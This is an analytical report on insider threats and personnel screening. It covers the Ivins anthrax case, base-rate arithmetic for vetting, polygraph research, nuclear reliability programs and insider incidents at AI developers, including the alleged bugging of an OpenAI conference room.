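- Early 2002: The researcher whose notebooks he had stolen told the FBI that he was obsessive and, she felt, unstable.
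- March 2003: Ivins received the Defense Department's highest award for civilian employees.
- April 2004: An FBI agent seized the flask, after investigators found that samples Ivins had given them in 2002 had come from other material.
- September 2004: The Army granted him a security clearance.
- 2005: He passed a Maryland State Police background check and bought two pistols.
- 1 November 2007: The FBI searched his house, and the Army ended his access to anthrax.
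- March 2008: The Army suspended his access to all laboratories because he had not promptly reported an accident. He survived an apparent suicide attempt the same month.
- 9 July 2008: He told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers. The police took him to hospital the next day.
- 24 July 2008: A psychiatric hospital released him.
- 29 July 2008: He died from an overdose he had taken about three days earlier.

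The September 2004 clearance is the strangest entry. The FBI had taken Ivins's flask five months before, and agents interviewed him about its contents the month he was cleared. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008), the US attorney in charge later said that investigators had told the laboratory of their concerns once the inquiry began to focus on Ivins, but did not say when that was. A lawyer the newspaper interviewed suggested that the FBI may not have wanted to alert him.

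By then the government could legally have restricted his access on reasonable suspicion alone. It is unclear whether anyone considered doing so. He may have eased suspicion by passing lie detector tests, according to one person close to the investigation who spoke to NPR (WYSU, 2008).

An early press report said Ivins kept his laboratory access until 10 July 2008, which contradicts the Army's dates. He was still coming to his office that month, so the reporters may have confused building access with laboratory access.

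### The case that never reached court

The government's case begins with genetic evidence. When technicians grew spores from the letters, a small share of the colonies looked different from the rest. Scientists traced the differences to mutations and developed tests for four of them. The letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, and the FBI gathered 1,070 samples of it from every laboratory it could identify that had the strain. Eight samples contained all four mutations, and investigators traced all eight to Ivins's flask. They concluded that the sender had grown the spores in the letters from material in that flask.

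That left a fairly small group of suspects. Fourteen people had access to the suite in September and October 2001, and the investigators also looked at people who had handled the material elsewhere. The investigators say they ruled out everyone except Ivins because the others lacked the skill or the opportunity.

The rest of the evidence, including the late nights, is circumstantial. The sender used a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, outside a building where Kappa Kappa Gamma had its local chapter. Ivins had a habit of driving long distances to mail packages under false names. His vaccine work was in trouble before the letters and recovered afterwards, which prosecutors offered as a motive. A week after the first search of his house, he threw away a book about hidden codes and went out at night to make sure the garbage truck had taken it.

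No witness or physical evidence placed him in Princeton on the relevant days. Laboratories searched the envelopes for hairs, fibres and fingerprints but found none that identified anyone, and the only human DNA came from an FBI technician. His lawyer, Paul Kemp, spoke of "a staggering lack of real evidence", and some of his colleagues still believed he was innocent.

The FBI had also spent years pursuing the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, another former researcher at the laboratory, partly because many people had reported him as suspicious. It cleared him after the genetic work pointed to a suite he had never had access to, and the government paid him $5.8 million to settle a lawsuit.

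In February 2011 a committee of the National Research Council finished an 18-month review of the science. Its chair, Alice Gast, described the evidence as "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). The committee did not contradict the FBI's view that Ivins sent the letters, but it could not have confirmed that view either, because the FBI had not asked it to review all the science in the case. It examined biological, physical and chemical evidence, but not handwriting, fingerprints or psychology. The FBI replied that it had relied on traditional detective work as well as science.

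The committee's finding matters because the genetic evidence narrowed the field to a few people. If the link to the flask is less certain than the FBI thought, the case depends more on the circumstantial evidence, much of which would look harmless if someone else had sent the letters. The case against Ivins is substantial, but no defence lawyer got to challenge it before a jury.

### The behavioral panel

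In July 2009 Royce Lamberth, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, authorised a study of Ivins's mental health and its lessons for preventing future attacks, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011). The nine people who carried it out called themselves the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel. Gregory Saathoff, a psychiatrist at the University of Virginia, chaired the panel and chose the other members, who were five psychiatrists, a physician specialising in toxicology and two American Red Cross officials.

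Saathoff (2023) recalled in *Insider Threat Behaviors in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001* that the panel had the whole investigative file, as well as Ivins's sealed psychiatric records, his e-mails, notes from hundreds of FBI interviews, and documents from the Red Cross and his laboratory. The panel finished its report in August 2010. A 285-page public version, with the most sensitive medical details removed, came out in March 2011. The full text was still under seal in 2023.

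The panel's main finding was that by 1980 Ivins had a long history of mental illness that would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance if anyone had known about it. He had signed several medical privacy waivers, so investigators could have obtained the records. *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (Ryan, 2011) quotes the panel's judgement that the information was "accessible to personnel had it been pursued". The panel also criticised his colleagues, because many of them saw him deteriorate in his last months at work, when he once had a black eye from a drunken fall, and did not report it.

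It recommended that the military require a medical waiver from everyone who seeks or holds a clearance, and that investigators be trained to recognise signs of mental illness and follow them up. The waiver alone would have made no difference to Ivins, since he had already signed several. Michael Woods, a former head of national security law at the FBI, said in 2008 that investigators do not normally read an applicant's medical records unless something points to a problem. The training therefore seems the more useful proposal, provided investigators also have time to make the calls.

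#### Objections to the panel

Saathoff had been an FBI consultant since the 1990s, had advised on the anthrax investigation, and by his own account first met the investigators in 2007. He also proposed the panel. The FBI supplied its files and paid $38,000 in expenses, but the members worked for free, and Saathoff said that no agency reviewed or altered the report before they completed it. *Psychologizing Bruce Ivins* (2011), a critical blog post, also objects to the panel's Red Cross members, because the panel examined Ivins's dealings with the Red Cross in a nine-page appendix that it did not publish.

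These ties do not much affect the findings about vetting, because whether an investigator called the psychiatrist is a question of fact and the waivers are signed documents. The findings also embarrass the government, so a panel that wanted to please it would have had little reason to invent them.

The ties matter more for the panel's views on guilt. The members found the FBI's case persuasive and wrote that Ivins was "psychologically disposed to undertake the mailings". They based that view largely on the FBI's own file, so it adds little independent support. A disposition is also poor evidence of a particular act, since hardly anyone who holds grudges or stalks women mails anthrax.

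The panel's members reject the idea that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). But they used Ivins's history to explain his choice of victims as revenge on imagined enemies. emptywheel's *FBI's Shrinks-4-Hire* (2011) complains that the panel's public summary gives no reason why he would have targeted Senator Patrick Leahy. Investigators had earlier pointed to Leahy's support for abortion rights, and Saathoff later cited the senator's doubts about the anthrax vaccine. Either could be true, but it is easy to find a motive once the suspect and the victim are both known.

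### Whether the attack was preventable

The panel concluded that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented", according to KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011), which quotes the Los Angeles Times. That conclusion holds only if someone had recorded the alarming facts, someone responsible for Ivins's access was entitled to see them, the rules at the time would have disqualified him, and removing him would have stopped the letters.

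The facts about Ivins were on record, but not all in one file. The psychiatrist who treated him in the late 1970s evidently knew a good deal. She had not seen him for two decades, yet in 2001 she immediately wondered whether he was behind the attacks. The counsellor he saw in 2000 knew about the poison. Ivins had admitted break-ins to some of the professionals who treated him, but the panel found he was careful about what he told each of them, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

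The waivers allowed investigators to request his records, but only if someone was investigating him. An Army spokesman told the Associated Press that the rules did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. A laboratory spokeswoman said that staff did have regular background checks before 2001, but she did not know how often. When the counsellor went to the police in 2000, there may have been no open investigation to which the warning could be added. The laboratory did not know about the warning, and no rule seems to have required the police to pass it on.

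People closer to Ivins also knew about some of his psychological problems. In June 2000 he described them to two women, one of whom still worked at the laboratory. Investigators later recovered e-mails about his paranoia from the laboratory's computers. His managers could perhaps have read those messages, but they had no particular reason to look.

The panel's argument is weakest on the rules in force at the time. The panel reasoned that Ivins's history would have kept him from holding a secret clearance, and that without one he could not have had access to anthrax. But Franz, the former commander, says that scientists did not need a clearance to handle the agents, and the Army says it granted Ivins one in September 2004, three years after the letters.

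These accounts may be compatible if the laboratory expected new staff in 1980 to qualify for a clearance, even though no rule required one for access to the freezer. In that case the Army might have turned Ivins away at the start. But if Franz is right about the later years, losing a clearance in 2000 would have barred Ivins from secret documents but not from working with anthrax. A commander who learned about the poison could surely have removed him anyway, though this would have been a matter of judgement because there was no rule to enforce.

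Removing Ivins could have prevented the letters only if he sent them. If he did, a refusal in 1980 would have prevented them, because he would never have created the flask. By 2000 he had been handling anthrax for two decades and could have kept some. Reviewers from Sandia, a national laboratory, found that Fort Detrick had little ability to detect such a theft, according to Truthout's *Secret Reports*. Still, prosecutors believe that the sender needed specialised laboratory equipment to prepare the letters, so losing his place at Fort Detrick would probably have made the crime much harder for Ivins, even if he had taken a sample home.

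The argument is therefore stronger for 1980 than for the months before the attack. In 1980, an investigator who telephoned the psychiatrist might have learned enough to keep Ivins out of the laboratory, if the redacted records are as alarming as the panel believes. The warnings were more specific in 2000, but there was no reliable way for them to reach anyone who controlled his access.

#### The problem of hindsight

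The panel read Ivins's records after the FBI had named him as a murderer. An investigator in 1980 would have seen a young scientist with good qualifications and no criminal record who had sought help from a psychiatrist. A rule that excluded him for seeking help would also have excluded other scientists who had done the same, nearly all of them harmless, and would have led others to avoid treatment or lie about it. Woods said in 2008 that any system will miss someone, and that the alternative is much closer scrutiny of everybody.

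Specialists are also poor at predicting which troubled people will become violent. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied the question after an Army psychiatrist was accused of fatally shooting 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Aftergood (2012) reports in *Violent Behavior Cannot Be Reliably Predicted, Panel Says* that the board concluded nobody can reliably predict such violence and that the military should concentrate on prevention and limiting the harm.

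A defender of the panel can answer that the laboratory didn't have to predict an anthrax attack. It only had to decide that a man who spoke of poisoning someone should not have unsupervised access to lethal bacteria, and most employers would find that easy. This is a good answer for 2000, when the counsellor had something specific to report, but it is less convincing for 1980 unless the redacted pages contain something equally specific.

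His last weeks show how hard it can be to judge whether someone is dangerous, even with good information. In July 2008 Ivins told his therapy group that he had a list of co-workers to kill, and federal agents found ammunition and body armour in his house. The panel believed that committing him to hospital prevented a mass shooting. But the psychiatric hospital evaluated him and decided after less than two weeks that he was not a danger to himself or others. It released him over the objections of the counsellor who had reported the threats, and he took the fatal overdose within about two days.

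## How well screening can pick out a rare dangerous insider

Ivins passed the checks that applied to him, but one case can't show how often screening fails. The wider problem is that harmful insiders are very rare, so even a fairly accurate check, carefully carried out, will flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones.

### The arithmetic of a rare trait

The sensitivity of a check is the share of dangerous people it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless people it passes. A false positive is a harmless person it flags. The base rate is the share of people checked who are dangerous.

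Take a hypothetical organisation with 2,000 staff, two of whom intend harm, so that the base rate is one in 1,000. It uses a check with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. On average the check flags 1.6 of the two dangerous people and 99.9 of the 1,998 harmless ones, or about 102 people altogether. The chance that any one of them is dangerous is

1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 99.9) = 1.6 percent, or about one in 63.

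A person flagged by the check is about 16 times as likely to be dangerous as the average employee, but a manager who dismissed everyone it flagged would lose about 100 harmless people to remove one or two dangerous ones. The check would flag 100 people even if nobody intended harm, so a large number of flags is not evidence of a serious threat.

If the organisation gives the 102 people a second check that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about six people fail both, and one in five of those is dangerous. However, the chance of catching a dangerous person falls from 80 to 64 percent, because passing either check is now enough to avoid detection. Giving everyone both checks and acting on a failure in either would catch 96 percent of dangerous people but flag almost 200 employees.

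It could also keep a single check and require stronger evidence before flagging anyone. The last row of the table shows this option, assuming that the stricter threshold flags 40 percent of dangerous people and 0.5 percent of everyone else.

| Hypothetical rule for flagging | Harmless people flagged | Dangerous people flagged, out of 2 | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
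| Fails one check | 99.9 | 1.6 | 1 in 63 |
| Fails both checks | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1 in 5 |
| Fails either check | 194.8 | 1.9 | 1 in 102 |
| Fails one check with a stricter threshold | 10.0 | 0.8 | 1 in 13 |

Flagging only people who fail two checks looks best in the table, but independent checks are hard to find. References from former colleagues and interviews with the applicant both depend on what the applicant has let other people see, and an infiltrator who has prepared for one has probably prepared for the other. If two checks always make the same mistakes, the second flags the same 102 people as the first.

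If about one person in 1,000 is dangerous, a check with 80 percent sensitivity would flag as many harmless people as dangerous ones even if it wrongly flagged only about one harmless person in 1,250. There seems to be no published estimate of the sensitivity or specificity of the suitability assessments that pathogen laboratories use, so nobody can say how far they are from that level of accuracy.

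### What the polygraph study found

The polygraph is one of the few personnel checks whose accuracy researchers have tried to measure. It records heart rate, breathing and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. US law restricts its use by private employers, so it is useful here mainly as evidence about screening in general.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the use of polygraphs on staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. It based its estimates of accuracy on 57 studies, all of which concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, so the researchers knew who was lying. The median accuracy index in the laboratory studies was 0.86. This index is the chance that the test would rate a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, not the percentage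 of results that are correct. Guesswork would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

The committee expected real screening to be less accurate. A screener doesn't know what an employee might be hiding, so has to ask general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information. Two people who have committed the same trivial lapse may understand that question differently and react differently. Spies also have more reason than student volunteers to learn how to control their responses.

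The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test with a generous accuracy index of 0.90. If the examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 employees fail, and 1,598 of those are loyal. If they set it to protect loyal employees, only 41 employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. This second threshold classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly. A test that passed everyone would be correct for 99.9 percent of them, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a test for something rare.

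The National Research Council committee concluded that federal agencies could not justify relying on the polygraph to screen employees. If agencies used it, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors sometimes use an imperfect screening test this way, but they can usually follow it with a more accurate one, and no such test exists to follow the polygraph. The committee also found no serious research on combining the polygraph with other checks, so the improvement from a second check in the hypothetical example remains theoretical.

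#### Research since 2003

The Department of Energy later cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph program from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018) reviewed later research on the most disputed polygraph method and concluded that the research had barely improved in quality and that the 2003 findings still stood.

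In a newer experiment, *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, an examiner correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty participants and 15 of 17 innocent ones. These figures exclude five other examinations in which the examiner saw signs of countermeasures, such as deep breathing. Even if the result held up outside the laboratory, the test would wrongly fail about 1,175 of the 9,990 loyal employees in the committee's illustration at the same error rate. The test also looks for knowledge of a particular crime, and someone screening staff usually has no crime to ask about.

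In studies of real screening, the weakness is different: nobody knows whether the employees actually lied. *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* examined the screening of bank employees. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, a critique of this line of work, objects that a reviewer's disagreement with the original examiner shows only that two people hold different opinions.

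Software can read far more records than a human investigator, but it has a similar problem because dangerous employees are still rare. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat*, reviewed AI tools that nuclear sites could use to score background records or detect unusual behaviour. They point out that so few insider incidents are known that developers have very little data to train or test these tools, and must use substitute measures that may not predict real performance.

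### What removals from nuclear programs show

The US military has run a reliability program for nuclear weapons staff since the early 1960s. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, compiled the Defense Department's annual figures for the program. In 1975 the program removed 5,128 of its 119,625 members, or 4.3 percent. In 1990 it removed 1,900 of 66,510, or 2.9 percent. Abrams attributes the decline mainly to the drug testing and zero-tolerance policy that the military introduced in 1981.

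The program removed about 66,000 people over those 16 years. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of removals, and mental, physical or character traits for 20 percent. Courts-martial, serious convictions and contempt for authority made up 16 percent, poor attitude 15 percent, alcohol abuse 11 percent and negligence 8 percent. None of these categories is for spying, theft or sabotage. Some of the people removed might have gone on to do something terrible, but it's impossible to tell from these figures how many.

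The 1990 total counts people whom the program had found and removed, and someone can have a poor attitude without being unstable. The total therefore doesn't justify Abrams's inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time.

Removal figures can also mislead because people are removed for reasons unrelated to their reliability. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001) covers a similar Energy Department program from 1992 to 2000. In a typical year, fewer than 5 percent of removals concerned loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most resulted from retirements, delayed paperwork or job changes.

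The military program, which was meant to detect instability, also missed people. Abrams describes a run of violence at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people held certification. Between January 1989 and January 1990, a certified Marine shot himself in a guard tower, and three other certified men who served or had served there murdered seven people between them. Recent reviews had found nothing wrong with any of the four. The violence did not involve nuclear weapons.

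One possible reason is that officials applied the standards unevenly. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, read 54 personnel files at one site for *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992). Six of the people had used drugs before joining the service, and officials had certified them without explaining why in the files. The rules gave little guidance on how recent or serious such behaviour had to be to disqualify someone. If two officials would decide the same case differently, the program has no single level of accuracy to measure.

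No published study appears to compare similar sites with and without a reliability program. Such a study would be very difficult for serious theft or sabotage, because even a site without a program might go decades without an incident. A clean record at a site with a program is therefore weak evidence that the program works. Researchers could more easily compare accidents, positive drug tests or rule violations, which are common enough to count.

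### Spies and scientists who had passed

Herbig (2017), in *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015*, studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. She notes that one of them, John Walker, betrayed the Navy's trust for 20 years. Authorities caught him in 1985, when they arrested a record 11 Americans for espionage. His case led the Defense Department to found the research centre that published Herbig's study. *Espionage*, an account of the research that followed, reports that many of the spies arrested around that time held high-level clearances.

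These cases prove that a clearance doesn't guarantee that someone is trustworthy, but they can't provide a failure rate for vetting. A study of known spies leaves out people whom vetting turned away, spies who haven't been caught, and the vast majority of people with clearances, who never betray anything.

#### The Winnipeg laboratory

A case at a Canadian pathogen laboratory was quite unlike the anthrax letters. In July 2019, police escorted Xiangguo Qiu and her husband, Keding Cheng, out of the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which works at the highest level of biological containment. The Canadian House of Commons' *The Nexus Between Science and National Security in Canada* (2024) describes them as acclaimed scientists and Canadian citizens originally from China. Both later lost their jobs.

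Taipei Times (2024) reported on more than 600 pages of records that the government released about the case. Reviews had found that the couple failed to protect sensitive information and assets and did not acknowledge collaborations with China. Canada's intelligence service concluded that Qiu had repeatedly lied about the extent of her work with Chinese organizations. These findings come from security reviews, which do not have to meet a criminal trial's standard of proof.

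Officials had already vetted both scientists, who held government security clearances until 2019. To grant a Canadian clearance, officials judge a person's loyalty as well as their honesty. The government withdrew the scientists' clearances because it doubted their loyalty and was concerned that a foreign entity could coerce or exploit them. The vetting had therefore covered the relevant risk, but officials could not take account of collaborations the scientists had not disclosed. The FBI's security risk assessment would probably not have excluded them either, unless an intelligence agency already suspected them of working for a foreign power.

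A rule that flagged every scientist with Chinese partners would mostly flag harmless people, because international collaboration is common in research. Concealing a collaboration is a better warning sign because fewer honest people do it. Detecting it requires comparing what scientists declare with their publications, patents and travel.

### The mistakes that organisations repeat

The arithmetic of screening matters most when the warning signs are faint. In some of the worst cases they were obvious, and the organisation did nothing. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, collected such failures from nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, armies, banks and other organisations. They warn managers against ten mistakes:

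- believing that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations
- expecting background checks to solve the problem
- assuming that someone will interpret warning signs correctly
- ruling out conspiracies between insiders
- relying on a single protective measure
- ignoring organisational culture and disgruntled staff
- forgetting that insiders know the security measures and can work around them
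- assuming that staff follow the security rules
- worrying only about people with malicious intentions
- concentrating on prevention and neglecting plans to limit the damage

Some of their cases show the limits of vetting. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant where he had been a trusted employee for many years. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers, forced the managers to help them open a vault, and stole £26 million, a crime that no assessment of the managers' characters could have predicted.

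Other insiders used their knowledge of the system. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who also spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether he was under investigation, and avoided transfers that would have required a polygraph.

Nidal Hasan, the Army psychiatrist who carried out the Fort Hood shooting, is a different case because he had hidden so little. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors. The Army kept detailed personal files only at an officer's current post and destroyed them when the officer moved on. His formal evaluations did follow him, but they were all positive, partly because the Army was short of officers at his level. Two offices of an FBI-run counterterrorism task force knew about his e-mails to a suspected terrorist, and each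 thought the other was watching him. A more accurate test would not have helped, because people already had the information and didn't act on it.

This is a good reason to think that dangerous insiders can be found despite the low base rate. Passing on a serious warning takes little effort and need not put anyone else under suspicion. The argument is weaker for ambiguous behaviour, where the published figures can mislead. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 percent of the saboteurs had worried supervisors or co-workers beforehand, and about 92 percent of the cases followed a setback such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. The 97 percent figure is a kind of sensitivity and doesn't measure how many harmless employees also worry their colleagues. If one in ten did, the hypothetical organisation would have about 200 harmless people under suspicion alongside its two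 dangerous ones.

Too many false alarms can also make people stop paying attention. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which holds enough enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. A new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards would have used to check them had been broken for months. The guards had apparently grown tired of investigating. Staff who receive a hundred mistaken reports about colleagues might well react the same way.

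Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong. Many organisations presumably make the same mistakes and suffer no attack, so their list of mistakes is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how much each one adds to the risk. They acknowledge, for example, that nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to theft of nuclear material.

### Other reasons to screen

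People who defend screening can accept the arithmetic and still argue that catching spies is only part of its purpose.

#### Deterrence

Some people who mean harm may not apply if they expect an investigation. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably deterred some violations and prompted some confessions. But these effects depend on people believing the test works, and the council found no direct scientific evidence of how large they are. It also found nothing to suggest that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real.

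Hanssen's case offers some support for deterrence, since a Justice Department review listed his belief that he could "get away with it" among his reasons for spying. But this supports monitoring people at work more than vetting them before they start. People whom vetting discourages from applying leave no record, so an institution can't tell how many were dangerous and how many disliked intrusive questions. Vetting is also unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service, which can choose whom it sends. If managers trust the deterrent too much, they may relax other precautions.

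#### Removing people who are impaired

Screening has a much better record with common problems. GAO's *NRC's Security Program* looked at people the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired before completing their background investigations. About 10 percent left after the investigations uncovered drug problems, financial trouble or other serious personal difficulties.

A flagged person is more likely to be a true case when the problem is common, as alcohol dependence is compared with malicious intent. Abrams reports that 6 percent of US military personnel described themselves as dependent on alcohol in 1988. If the same were true of the hypothetical organisation, 120 of its 2,000 staff would be dependent. A check for alcohol dependence with the same 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would flag 96 of them and 94 other people. About half of those flagged would therefore be true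 cases, compared with one in 63 for malicious intent.

Some evidence also suggests that the military's drug testing changed behaviour. Early surveys found similar rates of drug use among civilians and service members. By 1985, 13.7 percent of service members aged 18 to 25 had used drugs in the previous month, compared with 29 percent of civilians of the same age. The gap is large, although the testing covered the whole military, not just nuclear staff, and recruits may have differed from civilians in other ways.

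Removing impaired people mainly improves safety, which is reason enough to keep a drunk or exhausted technician away from a dangerous pathogen. It would reduce deliberate theft only if impaired people were more likely than others to steal.

#### Help and closer supervision

A false positive does less damage if it leads to a conversation instead of dismissal. GAO describes removal from the nuclear program as non-punitive and says the program encouraged people to step aside temporarily during an illness or a stressful period. ClearanceJobs (2025) reports that officials can still suspend a person's certification temporarily when unfavourable information emerges. An institution that responds this way can reasonably follow up weaker signs, which also fits the National Research Council's advice to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate.

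There is little evidence on whether helping flagged employees prevents harm. *Preventing and countering insider threats and radicalism in an Indonesian research reactor* (Wisnubroto, Khairul and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial program that assessed 20 of a reactor's 187 employees and judged none of them a likely threat. Some were notably dissatisfied with their jobs, and the researchers suggested counselling. Two disagreed with government policies and seemed sympathetic to banned groups, so the researchers advised managers to warn and "nurture" them. That may be kinder than dismissal, but an assessment of 20 people can't show whether it makes anyone safer. It could also easily lead employees to hide their political views.

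Counselling and closer supervision probably work best for people who are ill, in debt or unhappy at work, because they have something to gain from accepting help. Someone who has already decided to steal from the laboratory's freezer can attend counselling and still do it, so closer supervision protects the laboratory only if it limits what that person can do alone.

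## Known insider cases at AI developers

Only a few insider cases at AI developers are publicly known. Most concern trade secrets or private conversations. The clearest leak of model weights came from an employee of a developer's customer.

### Trade secrets at Google and xAI

In March 2024 federal authorities arrested Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in Newark, California. The Department of Justice announced an indictment accusing him of moving trade secrets and other confidential information from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliating himself with AI companies in China.

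An employee with a login can do this without breaking into anything. The two obvious signs an employer could notice are the transfer to an outside account and the second affiliation. As with the undisclosed collaborations in the Winnipeg laboratory case, a company would probably learn of the second affiliation only by checking staff declarations against other records, such as company registrations.

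This insider would be hard to classify. A foreign company may recruit an engineer, or the engineer may approach the company in the hope of a better career, and in both cases the engineer takes the files by the same route.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also made claims against a former engineer, in a civil lawsuit. Engineers often move between rival AI companies and can't leave behind what they know, so disputes of this kind tend to turn on what someone copied and not on what they learned.

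### The leaked Mistral model

In January 2024 a model belonging to Mistral, a French AI company, appeared on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. According to Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who argue that AI companies should borrow security practices from fields such as nuclear energy, it seems that Mistral had given the full model to a few other companies and that an employee of one of them leaked it. Mistral's chief executive responded by suggesting that the page credit the company.

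The leaker had authorised access and so counts as an insider, but they worked for one of Mistral's customers, and Mistral probably could not vet or monitor them. Any checks it ran on its own staff did not cover its customers' staff.

The model had 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Frontier weights are slow to move because they are so large, but size gives smaller models much less protection.

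The leaks of Mistral's model and Meta's LLaMA became public because people posted the files where anyone could find them. LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan a week after Meta announced it, although Meta had meant to release it gradually to researchers and partners. Someone who wanted to sell either model, or run it privately, would have had good reason to keep quiet.

A developer could prevent such leaks by letting outsiders use a model only through an interface that does not expose the weights. Volkov and colleagues think this is too strict for outside evaluators, who need the weights for a thorough examination. They propose secure reading rooms instead, where visitors give up their phones and cannot carry storage devices in or out. A milder option is a locked-down laptop with a working screen and keyboard but no working ports, which makes copying slow and error-prone.

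These ideas suit an evaluator who visits for a few weeks. They would have been less useful to Mistral's customers, who had the model to develop applications with it and could hardly run a product from a reading room. Volkov and colleagues treat the two kinds of access as similar because both amount to sharing weights, but this seems to overlook that difference.

### The recording device at OpenAI

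On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. The single charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

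The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Around 30 September, OpenAI staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. It was concealed in toilet paper and drew power from a USB port behind the television. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there since about 28 September. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. Alfozan, the defendant, was not authorised to use the room, but security cameras had recorded him near it on several dates before the discovery.

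Prosecutors allege that he entered the room on 5 October, after staff had found the recorder, and appeared to look behind the television. Security staff opened a bag he had left unattended in a different room that day and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which draws on a Justice Department statement.

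OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The alleged target was executives' conversations with each other, which restrictions on copying weights would not protect.

#### The alleged preparation

The government says Alfozan used a productivity tool before 28 September to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. A court filing also alleges that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. He allegedly also tried to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Reuters reported the filing in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which AsiaOne carried.

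An internal assistant of this kind is useful because it searches everything an employee is allowed to see and assembles an answer. It also helps someone planning a theft, who would otherwise have to open many documents or ask colleagues awkward questions. The queries evidently left some trace, since prosecutors can describe them. But most people who look up a room's capacity are planning a meeting, so an alert for every such query would flag much of the company. The alleged questions about Saudi ministers are more unusual, although these could also have an innocent explanation.

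Investigators also say that he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build the recorder, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. He allegedly researched speech-triggered recording, live listening and encryption of the memory card. OpenAI has described the recorder as sophisticated and designed to evade detection. If investigators are right about the chatbot, a device's sophistication is no longer good evidence that a foreign intelligence service supplied it, because one engineer could design such a device with a chatbot's help.

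#### What OpenAI's security caught

OpenAI's staff found the recorder quickly, within about two days of its apparent installation, and the cameras helped to identify a suspect. However, whoever planted the recorder had entered a restricted room, and nobody seems to have acted on the camera footage from earlier dates. Similarly, the entry records for Ivins's laboratory became useful once investigators knew what to look for.

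If later evidence holds up, the recording at OpenAI went unnoticed for weeks, longer than it first appeared. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A recorder installed on 28 September cannot have made the earlier recordings, so either there was another recorder or the same one had been somewhere else before.

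The government also alleges that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). A company can block or log uploads from its own machines, but it is far less likely to detect someone photographing a screen.

#### The dispute over a Saudi connection

In a memo arguing for keeping Alfozan in custody, prosecutors said that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Prosecutors also said that he had been days away from flying to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*).

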